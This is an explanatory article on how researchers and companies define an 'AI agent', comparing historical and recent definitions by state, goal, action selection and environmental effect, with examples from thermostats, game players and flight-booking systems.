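# What counts as an AI agent: definitions by state, action selection and environmental effect

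## What did "agent" mean in AI before language models, and what does it refer to now?

Computer scientists define an AI agent most broadly as a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. AI researchers have used the word "agent" since the 1970s but have never agreed on a stricter definition. Their proposals differ mainly in whether an agent must retain information over time, choose its own next step, or change something outside itself. Many also require it to have a goal.

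Companies now have to decide what counts as an AI agent when they write rules. In November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warned that the broad wording could also affect award-search tools, which look for seats travellers can buy with frequent-flyer points.

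The word "agent" can refer to a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) cites a research paper whose agents learn to play hide-and-seek and find treasure this way.

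The other system books travel. On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced that Booked AI's travel agent had completed a real airline purchase, from search through booking and payment to ticketing (FinWave Japan, *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了*, 2026). The customer reviewed the flight and fare in a conversation and approved that booking at that price. A Mastercard system tied the approval to the transaction, so a payment that didn't match the approval would be blocked. The card number stayed in Basis Theory's vault, and the travel agent never received it. This was a demonstration, but similar products are reaching customers. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, and *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (Rijo, 2026)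 reports on hotel bookings through Google's AI search.

The game player and the booking system have little in common except the name "agent". The player learned by trial and error, its moves have no effect outside the game, and it doesn't act on anyone's behalf. The booking system buys a ticket with a customer's money and permission. Bent, who wants researchers to redefine the term, draws a similar contrast between the hide-and-seek players and a group of connected language models that make medical decisions. Both papers have "agent" in the title and base their arguments on the term.

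### Environment, observation, action, policy and goal

The same diagram describes both systems. It has one box for the system and another for its environment, meaning everything outside the system that it can observe or change. An arrow from the environment to the system represents an observation, the information that reaches the system at a given moment. An arrow from the system back to the environment represents an action. The action may change the environment, which then produces the next observation, and the cycle repeats.

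Inside the left-hand box sits a policy, the rule that maps what the system has observed and stored to what it does. If *o* is the current observation, *s* is the information that the system has stored from earlier events and *a* is the action, then a policy π is a function

*a* = π(*s*, *o*).

The system may also update *s* after each step, so the same observation can lead to a different action later. The formula allows π to be anything from a single "if" statement to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

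A goal is a state of the environment that the system's actions tend to bring about, or a preference for some states over others. It has no arrow in the diagram and need not be a separate item inside the system. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* allows for agents that do not know their own preferences, because a designer has built them in. The same textbook lists everything an agent's behaviour can depend on: prior knowledge, stimuli from the environment, past experience, goals or preferences, and the basic actions it can take.

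For the hide-and-seek player, the environment is the game, an observation is whatever the player can detect in it, and an action is a move. Reinforcement learning shapes the policy, with a reward standing in for the goal. Bent reports that Sutton and Barto, who wrote a standard textbook on the method, describe an agent similarly: it has goals concerning the state of the environment, can sense that state to some extent, and can act to affect it. They add that an agent should be able to learn from its own experience. For the booking system, the environment consists of airline databases, payment services and the customer. The observations are search results and messages, the actions are searches and purchases, and the goal is a sentence the customer types.

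### The language model and the agent loop

Programs that take instructions in ordinary sentences now usually use a language model, a program that receives text and produces more text. The model processes text as tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

To buy a flight rather than just write about one, a language model needs tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call, such as a search, a file edit or a payment. The model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, and ordinary software around the model carries it out and returns the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model responds with either a final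 message or a tool call. If it responds with a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

The following invented example has three turns. A turn here means one call to the model and whatever the software does in response, though Bolin uses the word for the whole run, from the user's message to the final reply. A customer asks for the cheapest direct flight from London to Lisbon on Friday and allows the program to book it if the fare is below £150.

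In the first turn the software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of two tools (one searches for flights, the other books them) and the customer's message. The model writes a call to the search tool with the two cities and the date. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text: three direct flights, the cheapest at £118.

In the second turn, the model receives the earlier input plus the first tool call and its result, and writes a call to the booking tool for the £118 flight. The software makes the booking and adds the airline's confirmation.

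In the third turn, the model receives the text again, with the confirmation at the end, and writes a message telling the customer that she has a seat. The loop stops because the message contains no tool call. If the cheapest fare had been £170, the model might have written a question to the customer in the second turn, and the loop would have stopped there.

The growing text connects the three turns. Codex sends the entire history with each request, so the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. A long task may involve hundreds of tool calls and could fill the context window, so when the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

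In the diagram's terms, a tool call is an action, a tool result is an observation, and the accumulated text is the stored information. The policy is mostly the large language model (LLM), though the software contributes by deciding what text the model receives. Engineers disagree about which part is the agent. Bolin applies the word to the software, which he also calls the "harness", and treats the model as something the agent queries. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, centres his definition on the model: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had earlier gathered 211 definitions from Twitter users, which a language model sorted into 13 groups, and had avoided the word for years because of the confusion. By September 2025 he thought that people who build such systems mostly meant tools in a loop, but he still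 expected others to compare agents to travel agents or talk about replacing employees.

Bolin writes that an agent loop is at the heart of every AI agent, which is true of the systems he has in mind. The hide-and-seek player also cycles through observation and action, but it uses no language model, makes no tool calls and does not finish by sending a message.

### The term from 1973 to 1999

Bent traces the word "agent" in AI to what she identifies as the first indexed publication to contain it, *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973). The paper proposed building all of computing from one kind of object, the actor, which it described as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Actors only send messages to other actors, and functions, processes, databases and numbers all count as actors. The paper uses "agent"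 to explain "actor", without requiring that an actor perceive an environment or pursue a goal. The emphasis on a script is also close to the reverse of later usage, in which people use "agent" to say that nobody scripted the behaviour.

*Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) says that mainstream AI researchers paid relatively little attention to building agents until the mid to late 1980s, and that interest then spread quickly into robotics, data communications and interface design. The paper opens with imagined scenes from the future. In one of them, a digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper, looks into travel arrangements without prompting and presents the cheapest and most convenient options. The booking system of 2026 also buys the ticket, but unlike the imagined assistant, it doesn't start work until someone asks.

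Three definitions from 1995 and 1996 still shape the discussion. The shortest, from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, says that an agent is anything we can regard as perceiving its environment with sensors and changing it with effectors, the parts it acts with. The two-box diagram shows the same idea. Bent credits the textbook with a longer list that includes persistence, adaptation and the pursuit of goals, but the short definition requires none of them.

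Wooldridge and Jennings separated two notions. Under the weak notion of agency, which they considered relatively uncontentious, an agent is a hardware or software system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
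- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does more than respond.

The stronger notion also requires that designers conceive of or build the system using concepts usually applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers went further and included emotions.

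Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that disagreement over terminology hardly matters if people are building useful applications. But they also saw a danger that "agent" would become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse and likely to confuse researchers. They repeated a remark by Carl Hewitt, who co-wrote the 1973 paper, that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses people who work on AI.

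In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected about ten definitions of "agent" from companies, universities and the web, and asked why the definitions disagreed. A group at Apple required an agent to be persistent and dedicated to a specific purpose. IBM's definition required it to act on behalf of a user or another program. Another required purposeful action in the real world, which excludes all software. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition "grew directly out of the set of examples" its writer had in mind, and they admitted that theirs did too. Their explanation still works thirty years later. People who build coding assistants think of agents in terms of tools in a loop, while people who train game players think in terms of reward.

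Franklin and Graesser also noticed that the definitions drew on two everyday meanings of "agent", one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission. The hide-and-seek player is an agent only in the first sense. The booking system is an agent in both, and the second probably matters more to the airline and the customer. Franklin and Graesser built on the first sense, since anyone who acts for another must be able to act. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it senses later.

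The last clause is meant to exclude ordinary programs. If an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program meets Russell and Norvig's definition. A payroll program, which reads hours and prints payslips, fails the narrower definition for two reasons. The payslips do not normally change what it reads next, and after one run it stops until somebody starts it again. A spell checker run on a finished document typically fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as the writer types might pass.

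According to a 1999 textbook edited by Weiss and quoted by Bent, there was still no universally accepted definition of "agent", and the only general consensus was that autonomy was central.

### Why a thermostat qualifies

Franklin and Graesser recognized that a thermostat meets their definition, although the payroll program does not. A thermostat is part of the room whose temperature it senses. It acts by switching a heater on or off, which changes its next reading, and it does this for as long as it has power. Its agenda is to hold a set temperature, and the definition explicitly allows an agenda supplied by a designer. Its policy is a single rule that turns the heater on if the reading is below the setting and off otherwise. *Agents Situated in Environments* also counts the thermostat as an agent, at the simple end of a range that extends to teams of robots and society.

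A thermostat qualifies as an agent because the conditions concern whether a system senses its environment, acts on it, and thereby affects what it senses later. They set no minimum for how many actions are available, how much the system stores, or how much computation its policy performs between observation and action. Franklin and Graesser accepted this consequence and called the resulting class too large to be useful as it stood. They proposed dividing it by further properties, such as learning, mobility, communication with others, and flexibility, meaning that a system's actions are not scripted.

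One reply is that a broad definition does no harm. Russell and Norvig meant the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss a similar example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who describes a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. The description is coherent but adds nothing, because we understand the switch well enough to explain it mechanically. On this view, "agent" is a way of describing a system that is useful when simpler descriptions are inadequate. That suits a researcher choosing a model, but it is less help to an airline deciding which programs may use its website, because whether a program counted as an agent would depend on how well the person reading the rule understood the program.

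Current commercial usage is also broad, but it depends on whether a system contains a language model, whereas the definitions of the 1990s depended on behaviour. In Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent?*, which revisits the 1996 definition and its thermostat example, Don Schuerman of the software company Pegasystems complains that people now call anything an agent if it does something and contains a language model. That usage excludes the thermostat and the hide-and-seek player but includes a program that summarises a document once and stops.

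A narrower behavioural definition can keep the diagram's two boxes and two arrows but add requirements for what the system stores, how its policy chooses an action, or how the action changes the environment. Which of these requirements should a system meet to count as an agent?

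## What must a system be able to do to count as an agent?

Two recent papers define an agent by what it can do, regardless of what its maker calls it. Bent sets three minimum requirements and then grades the systems that meet them. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, names four components that every agent has.

### Three requirements and five dimensions

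Bent took her requirements from themes that recur in Russell and Norvig's textbook and in two 2023 papers on the governance and harms of agent-like systems. A system has to meet all of them:

- Environmental impact: the system takes actions that alter its environment meaningfully and persistently, and other parts of the system or outside observers can detect the change. A basic chatbot, which only turns input into output, fails.
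- Goal-directed behaviour: the system works towards a defined objective, which may come from a person or from the system itself. The goal must adapt to the environment, which rules out "fixed optimization targets", and the system must pursue it by planning and carrying out several steps. A language model that picks each reply from the immediate context alone fails.
- State awareness: the system keeps and updates some representation of its environment, which influences its decisions and lasts from one interaction to the next. A model that processes each input afresh fails.

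If a system passes, Bent then places it on five dimensions. Together they describe its "agenticness", her word for the degree to which a system has the characteristics people associate with agents. She avoids "agency" because it usually refers to a being's ability to act intentionally and meaningfully in a social or moral setting. Each dimension has three levels, which she illustrates with examples but does not measure.

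| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Limited, predefined actions: a robotic arm that picks up parts from set places | Flexible choice of actions from several kinds of input: a delivery robot | New combinations of actions in unstructured surroundings: a household robot that cooks |
| Goal-directed behaviour | One goal in a narrow domain, with adjustable methods: an inventory system | Several interdependent goals: a project-management assistant | Abstract goals that the system forms and refines: a teaching system |
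| Temporal coherence | Short-term memory: a smart home that recalls recent settings | Memory across conversations: a personal assistant | Layered memory spanning months: a scientific research system |
| Learning and adaptation | Periodic retraining: a document classifier | Learning during operation: a factory quality checker | Continuous learning that carries over to new areas: a traffic-control system |
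| Autonomy | Preset responses to known errors: a trading system | A choice among recovery strategies: an inspection drone | New solutions to new failures: a factory control system |

Learning and autonomy both involve coping with the unexpected. Bent distinguishes learning, which improves a system's later performance, from autonomy, which keeps the system working at the moment something goes wrong.

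A system can reach different levels on different dimensions. Bent rates a standard robot vacuum cleaner as intermediate for temporal coherence, because it stores a map and a cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it can handle simple errors and return to its charger. But it cannot improve with experience, so learning can hardly be a condition of being an agent. Yet Bent excludes static expert systems, which answer specialist questions from a fixed body of knowledge, partly because they cannot learn. Her other reason, that they do not interact with an environment, is sounder. The document classifier in the table is a similar inconsistency, because she says elsewhere that basic classification systems fail the minimum requirements. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) makes the requirements even less clear by calling the five dimensions components of what constitutes an AI agent,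 since the vacuum cleaner would probably fail if all five were required.

### Goal, policy generator, memory and environment interface

Foster starts from the process, the unit in which an operating system runs a program. In his summary, "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". He writes an agent as a tuple, an ordered list of components:

(*G*, Π, *M*, *E*).

One of his examples is an agent that monitors a cloud deployment, meaning software, such as an online shop, that runs on computers in a remote data centre.

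- *G* is the goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change. Here it could be an instruction to keep pages loading within a second at reasonable cost, which leaves open what to do if speed becomes expensive.
- Π is the policy generator, which determines courses of action while the system runs, using the goal, observations, memory and available actions. When pages slow down, the agent might run a diagnostic, find that the trouble began with the morning's software update, and reverse the update. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance.
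- *M* is memory, accumulated state that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour. It might include a note that adding computers did nothing for a similar slowdown last month.
- *E* is the environment interface, the set of actions the agent can take and observations it can receive. This agent can add computers, run diagnostics and reverse changes, and it receives loading times and error messages.

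The capital Π stands one level above the π of the two-box diagram, because the generator produces policies. If *H* is the set of possible histories of observations and actions, and *A* is the set of available actions, then Π produces a policy

π: *H* → *A*

for a given goal and memory, and may revise it repeatedly as events unfold. Foster offers the tuple as a conceptual breakdown. He leaves a formal model, which would have to say exactly how Π works and when a goal counts as satisfied, to later research.

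Foster calls the definition "deliberately restrictive". A language model on its own does not qualify because it has no memory and pursues no goal from one interaction to the next. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a configuration its owner has specified, does not qualify either. It acts without prompting and has something like a goal, but it applies corrective steps a developer wrote, so it has a fixed policy and no generator. Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended generators, and reserves "agent" for the last of these.

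That boundary is not entirely firm. As Foster acknowledges, a language model is itself a fixed function once training ends. One could therefore describe the model, its stored text and the surrounding software as one enormous policy that existed all along. He answers that the designers did not have to list the relevant behaviours or supply a model of the particular task. This makes agenthood depend partly on how people built the system. Evaluators can still test the system's ability by giving it a goal its designers did not foresee and checking whether it produces a workable course of action.

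Foster leaves authority out of the tuple. A program may be able to delete a database without having permission, and permission is part of the relationship between the agent and whoever it acts for. His definition therefore covers only the first of the two everyday meanings of "agent", one who acts and one who acts on another's behalf. Under this definition, a program that buys a ticket without anyone's consent could be an agent just as much as one with the customer's approval.

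### How the two lists compare

| | Bent | Foster |
|---|---|---|
| State | State awareness | *M*, memory |
| Action selection | No separate requirement; planning falls under goal-directed behaviour | Π, the policy generator |
| Environmental effect | A measurable, lasting change | *E*, the available actions and observations |
| Goal | Goal-directed behaviour | *G*, the goal specification |

The lists agree most closely on state. Bent is stricter on effect than the four-component definition, in which *E* covers what an agent could do. A monitoring agent that has so far only watched could therefore still have all four components.

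Bent and Foster differ most over action selection. Bent lists goal-directed behaviour where Foster lists the generation of actions. Both require that a system's steps serve an objective, but Foster also requires that the system work out the steps itself. Bent's planning requirement narrows the gap, but she accepts quite simple planning, such as a vacuum cleaner's routine of navigating and recharging. Her example of the lowest level of autonomy is a trading system with predetermined fallback strategies. Foster classes trading systems as programs that merely execute a policy, because analysts define their strategies.

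This difference affects how engineers check a system before release. They can inspect and test a policy that already exists, but if the system will generate its policy later, they have to consider every policy it might produce, which Foster thinks may be impossible in practice. He recommends placing important limits outside the generator, in a small trusted program that blocks forbidden actions whatever policy the generator produces. His definition covers only systems that create this problem, while Bent's also covers simpler machines that don't.

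### Why abilities and not labels or architecture?

The label "agent" is unreliable because companies define the word to suit their own products. Bent quotes definitions from the AI company Anthropic and the software company LangChain, and both definitions require a large language model. She argues that such definitions overlook much of the research on agents.

A system's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, is also a poor guide to whether it is an agent. Bent points out that two systems with similar overall designs can fall on different sides of her threshold because of details in how people build and deploy them. Her main borderline case, a language model with tools, may qualify if its tool calls have a real effect, it maintains a clear representation of state and it pursues a goal. A diagram of the system's parts would not show whether it meets any of these conditions.

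Foster's reason has more to do with engineering. He considers it incomplete to treat agents as applications of foundation models (large neural networks trained on broad data, including today's language models). He wants a unit to which engineers can attach budgets, permissions and monitors, much as an operating system attaches memory limits to a process. Engineers need those controls because the system generates its own behaviour, whichever model it contains.

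A list of abilities also helps testers decide what to examine. Lassiter and Bent observe that people use "agent" for systems that call tools, independently pursue a long objective or adapt over time, although each kind needs a different evaluation. They also cite research in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

Bent considers an objection she associates with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that strict boundaries could stifle creativity and exclude valuable work. She replies that the word "agent" is already too broad to be useful and that her dimensions preserve flexibility. The reply is only partly convincing, because the dimensions apply only to systems that meet the minimum requirements, so a system that narrowly fails them isn't described at all.

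### Do fixed targets rule out reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement-learning researchers widely adopted the word "agent" in the 1990s, but Bent's ban on fixed optimization targets would seem to exclude many of their systems. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the field relies on a person to define the reward function, the rule that gives the numerical reward. According to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", anything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines when this holds, and treats the goal as coming before the workings of the environment. The agent learns the behaviour that achieves the goal.

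Read literally, Bent's requirement excludes a game player trained with an unchanging reward. She is very unlikely to mean this, since she criticises other definitions for being too narrow, and the systems in her own examples keep their ultimate goals. The inventory system adapts to storage space and urgent orders while its core aim stays the same, and the vacuum cleaner only ever cleans. These examples suggest a more lenient reading, in which the final objective may stay fixed if the intermediate aims and methods respond to circumstances. The hide-and-seek player might qualify on that reading, but it would still have to plan, and it is unclear whether a network that maps each observation directly to a move does so.

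The literal reading also fits badly with a definition by ability. Reward shapes a game-playing system during training, but the trained system can run without reward. Whether its target was fixed therefore depends on how it was trained, and a system trained another way might make exactly the same moves.

Some reinforcement-learning researchers share part of her dissatisfaction. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field should treat learning as adaptation rather than as finding the solution to a task. They also recommend a more nuanced view of the reward hypothesis. But their proposal concerns how to study agents, not which systems count as agents.

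Foster would probably exclude most game players because their world is closed, regardless of whether their goals are fixed. He accepts that reinforcement learning can produce behaviour nobody anticipated, but he groups it with methods that depend on a model of states and actions built before the system runs.

### Can an observer establish a goal from behaviour alone?

Both definitions require a goal, but an outsider testing a system's abilities cannot infer its goal from its behavior without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved this. The paper is about inferring what humans want, but the argument applies to any system with a policy.

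They divide behaviour into a reward function *R*, which represents what the system wants, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for a pair such that *p*(*R*) = π. But every reward function fits, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π.

A program that always buys the cheapest ticket may want cheap tickets and be good at getting them, want expensive tickets and be reliably terrible at getting them, or want nothing at all. The second explanation fits as well as the first. Suppose a planner *p* turns a reward *R* into the program's behavior π, and an opposite planner −*p* treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, because the two minus signs cancel.

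Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The opposite pair adds little more than two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. The pair in which the system has no goals is simpler still, because it consists of little besides the policy. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language for measuring length. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people can read one another's goals because they share assumptions about how rational people are.

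An observer can learn much more with such an assumption. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that the observed agent behaves optimally. An observer who can choose the environments can then remove all ambiguity about the agent's reward except superficial differences, such as its scale. For the ticket buyer, the observer might offer a choice of flights in which the cheapest is also the slowest or has the fewest stops. If the program might be incompetent, however, no number of such trials is guaranteed to identify its reward.

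Another approach is to name a goal first and measure how well it accounts for the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this, using the example of a mouse in a maze that scores +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 otherwise. The mouse counts as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is optimising this score. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese can rate as highly as one that reliably finds it, because the measure reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

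In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reply that the answer depends on how the observer describes the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the same run through the maze fits all three. They conclude that these measures show how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of it, but accept that the measures can be useful if researchers use them in suitable settings and state their assumptions.

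How well a system performs is an imperfect measure of whether it is pursuing a goal, because performance also depends on ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was asked to reach a goal square on a grid, one move at a time. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest grids and 66.6% on the most maze-like ones. The lower scores on harder grids are weak evidence that the model was pursuing the goal any less.

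The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, the map it seemed to be acting on. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many failures look like attempts to reach the goal with a poor map. The evidence is only suggestive, because the model's moves overall matched the real grid somewhat better than the reconstructed one, and changing the internal activity in a single layer did not affect what the model did.

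In another version of the task, Arghal and colleagues left a key on the grid but removed the door it opened. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Someone who saw only those runs might well conclude that the key was a goal. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Both Bent and Foster allow a person to supply the goal, so for many current systems nobody has to infer it from scratch. The booking program's goal is in the customer's request, and a tester can check whether the program's behaviour serves that goal as fares, routes and instructions change. Lassiter and Bent describe a test of whether a goal stays stable under ambiguity and attempts to redirect the system. Bent also allows goals that the system generates itself, which are much harder to verify because there may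 be no written version to compare with the behaviour.

### Does an agent need every item on the list?

Other papers set different minimum requirements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) requires only that a software system contain at least one AI model and take actions in an environment. Its definition doesn't mention memory or a goal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) includes among its types of agent the "simple reflex agent", which follows predefined rules linking conditions to actions. Bent would exclude this type because it doesn't plan or store state, and Foster would exclude it because its policy is fixed.

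*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) has a longer list of requirements: standing intent, situated perception, an appraisal of significance, constrained selection, and feedback with revision. It doesn't name memory or a lasting effect, although revision presumably requires some memory. Even the need for a goal is open to dispute. Lassiter and Bent write that the independent pursuit of goals has not historically been a criterion for agenthood, which is hard to reconcile with the 1995 definition that included pro-activeness.

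If the definition of an agent didn't require a goal, a database could qualify, since it stores information and changes when people use it. If it didn't require a lasting effect on the environment, a program that remembers a customer's preferences and recommends flights but never books one could qualify. Many people would call the flight program an agent, but few would call the database one. The case for requiring a goal therefore seems stronger than the case for requiring a lasting effect, unless the definition is meant to identify systems that can cause damage.

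State is the hardest requirement to judge. Bent calls temporal coherence a foundation for the other abilities, but a system could complete some tasks with several steps without memory. In the grid experiment, the model could see the entire grid before each move, an arrangement Arghal and colleagues chose partly to keep memory from affecting the results. A system could cross such a grid by choosing each move from the current view alone, and it would fail Bent's state requirement however well it chose its route.

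Few useful environments are so visible. A booking program that keeps no record of its payment may buy the same ticket twice. It could avoid this by checking the airline's records, but then it relies on memory outside itself.

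## What counts as persistent state?

Bent and Foster both require memory, but a tester needs a more exact criterion than theirs to decide whether a booking program has state if it keeps no notes of its own and relies on the airline's records.

### A test for state

Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, describes an agent with two functions. The first chooses an action from the agent's memory, and the second updates the memory once the environment has responded:

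*a*ₜ = π(*m*ₜ)

*m*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*m*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

Here *m*ₜ is the memory at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action and *o*ₜ₊₁ is the observation that follows. *m* replaces the *s* of the two-box diagram because papers on this subject use *s* for the state of the environment. Each memory depends on the previous one, so an event at the first step can influence an action at the hundredth.

The simplest update adds each action and observation to a list and deletes nothing, but most systems keep less. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), which studies decisions by agents that cannot see their whole environment, describes an agent that keeps only a fixed number of its latest observations and actions.

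A test follows from the two equations. In a system without state, the update ignores the old memory and the last action, so the next action depends only on the latest observation. The same observation then always leads to the same action. If a tester finds two histories that end in the same observation but lead to different actions, the system must be carrying something forward from the past:

π(*U*(*m*, *a*, *o*)) ≠ π(*U*(*m*′, *a*′, *o*)).

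Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different actions by chance. A tester therefore has to repeat each history many times and compare how often each action occurs. The test is better at finding state than at ruling it out, because the tester may never try a history that would reveal it. A log that a program writes but never reads does not count as state, because it cannot change what the program does.

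### The thermostat's one bit

The thermostat described earlier has a single threshold and no state. If the threshold is 20 degrees, the heater is on at 19.5 and off at 20.5, whatever the temperature was an hour ago.

Many thermostats have two thresholds, so that the heater doesn't keep switching on and off around one temperature. Suppose the thermostat turns the heater on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and otherwise leaves it as it was. Four readings in a row might give this:

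| Reading | 18° | 20° | 22° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | on | on | off | off |

The thermostat reads 20 degrees twice, with the heater on the first time and off the second. It passes the test, and its memory is a single bit, "on" or "off".

State alone is therefore easy to provide, since a switch that stays where somebody left it is enough. Bent requires a representation of the environment, but the thermostat's bit is arguably one, since it records whether the room was last too cold or too warm. To exclude the thermostat on grounds of memory, a definition would have to specify how much or what kind of information a system must store, and neither Bent nor Foster does.

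The test's result also depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary. Suppose the thermostat stores nothing but has a wire that detects whether the heater is running. Its observation is then "20 degrees, heater running" in one case and "20 degrees, heater not running" in the other. These are different inputs, so the thermostat by itself has no state, although the thermostat and heater together still do. Likewise, the booking program that consults the airline's records has no state of its own, but the program and the records together do.

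### Where a language-model system keeps its state

A single call to a language model is stateless. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine how likely each possible next token is, given the text in the prompt. The call doesn't change the weights, and the next call starts from the text in its own prompt.

The agent loop supplies the missing state by sending the model the earlier text again. If a customer types "Book it" just after the program has shown her a flight to Lisbon for £118, the program calls the booking tool. If she types the same words at the start of a new conversation, it has to ask which flight she means. The same message led to different actions after different histories, so the program has state. The model inside it still has none, and it responded differently only because it received two different prompts.

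The context window is the first place where such a system keeps state. Its contents usually last for one task or conversation, or less if the software shortens the text along the way. Some systems also carry forward the model's intermediate calculations as numbers, and researchers call these stored numbers latent memory. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on personalised assistants, describes latent memory as efficient but typically lost when a session ends.

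Notes and databases last longer. The software saves text, later searches for saved text that seems relevant, and puts what it finds into the prompt. In an example from *MAPLE*, an assistant stores the fact that a user called Sarah "prefers code examples over prose explanations". Sarah can read, correct or delete the entry, and a developer can check which entries the assistant retrieved before a particular answer.

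A system can also leave files in its environment and read them later. A programming assistant that edits a project can read its earlier edits the next day, even if no one meant them as memory. This makes memory hard to separate from the environment. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, classifies changing a shared memory as an action on the environment, alongside editing a codebase.

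Finally, experience can change the model's weights or a small set of extra weights attached to it. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists several research systems that do this, including Titans, whose memory module keeps training while the system is in use and prioritizes surprising inputs. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) describes another, MemVerse, which periodically transfers selected knowledge from a written store into a separate memory model. According to the same paper, memory held as weights or intermediate numbers is generally harder to inspect, edit or trace to a particular observation than written records.

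The location of state therefore affects whether anyone can remove it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a retention policy for an imaginary insurance company's assistant. Some of its entries are:

| What the system keeps | For how long | Can a request for erasure reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Until the session ends | Yes |
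| Earlier conversations | 30 days | Yes |
| Long-term memory of stated facts | 180 days, renewed by use | Yes, including summaries |
| Answers saved for reuse with similar questions | 7 days, or until the source documents change | Yes, if the request erases a document that the answer cites |
| Weights after further training | As long as the model is in use | No, except by retraining or experimental "unlearning" |

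The saved answers are easy to overlook, but they let the assistant reuse an answer it wrote for one employee when it replies to another. Its behavior can therefore depend on a conversation the second employee never saw.

### How long must state last?

The booking program stores the search results until it has bought the ticket. If it then deletes them, is that enough memory for the program to count as an agent?

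Foster appears to require more. He distinguishes memory *M* from "ephemeral working state", and his example of a qualifying system maintains context across conversations. On a strict reading, the text that builds up during one booking is only working state. Bent requires a representation that lasts from one interaction to the next, but an interaction could be a tool call or a conversation.

In *Mind the Gap*, a critique of official definitions, Osmond and Jego (2026) consider persistence unnecessary for a system to count as an agent. They argue that a system that plans and carries out several steps with a single model, "without persistence", already has the tools and loop that make agents risky. They think a definition reserved for more elaborate systems would give this one a safe harbour.

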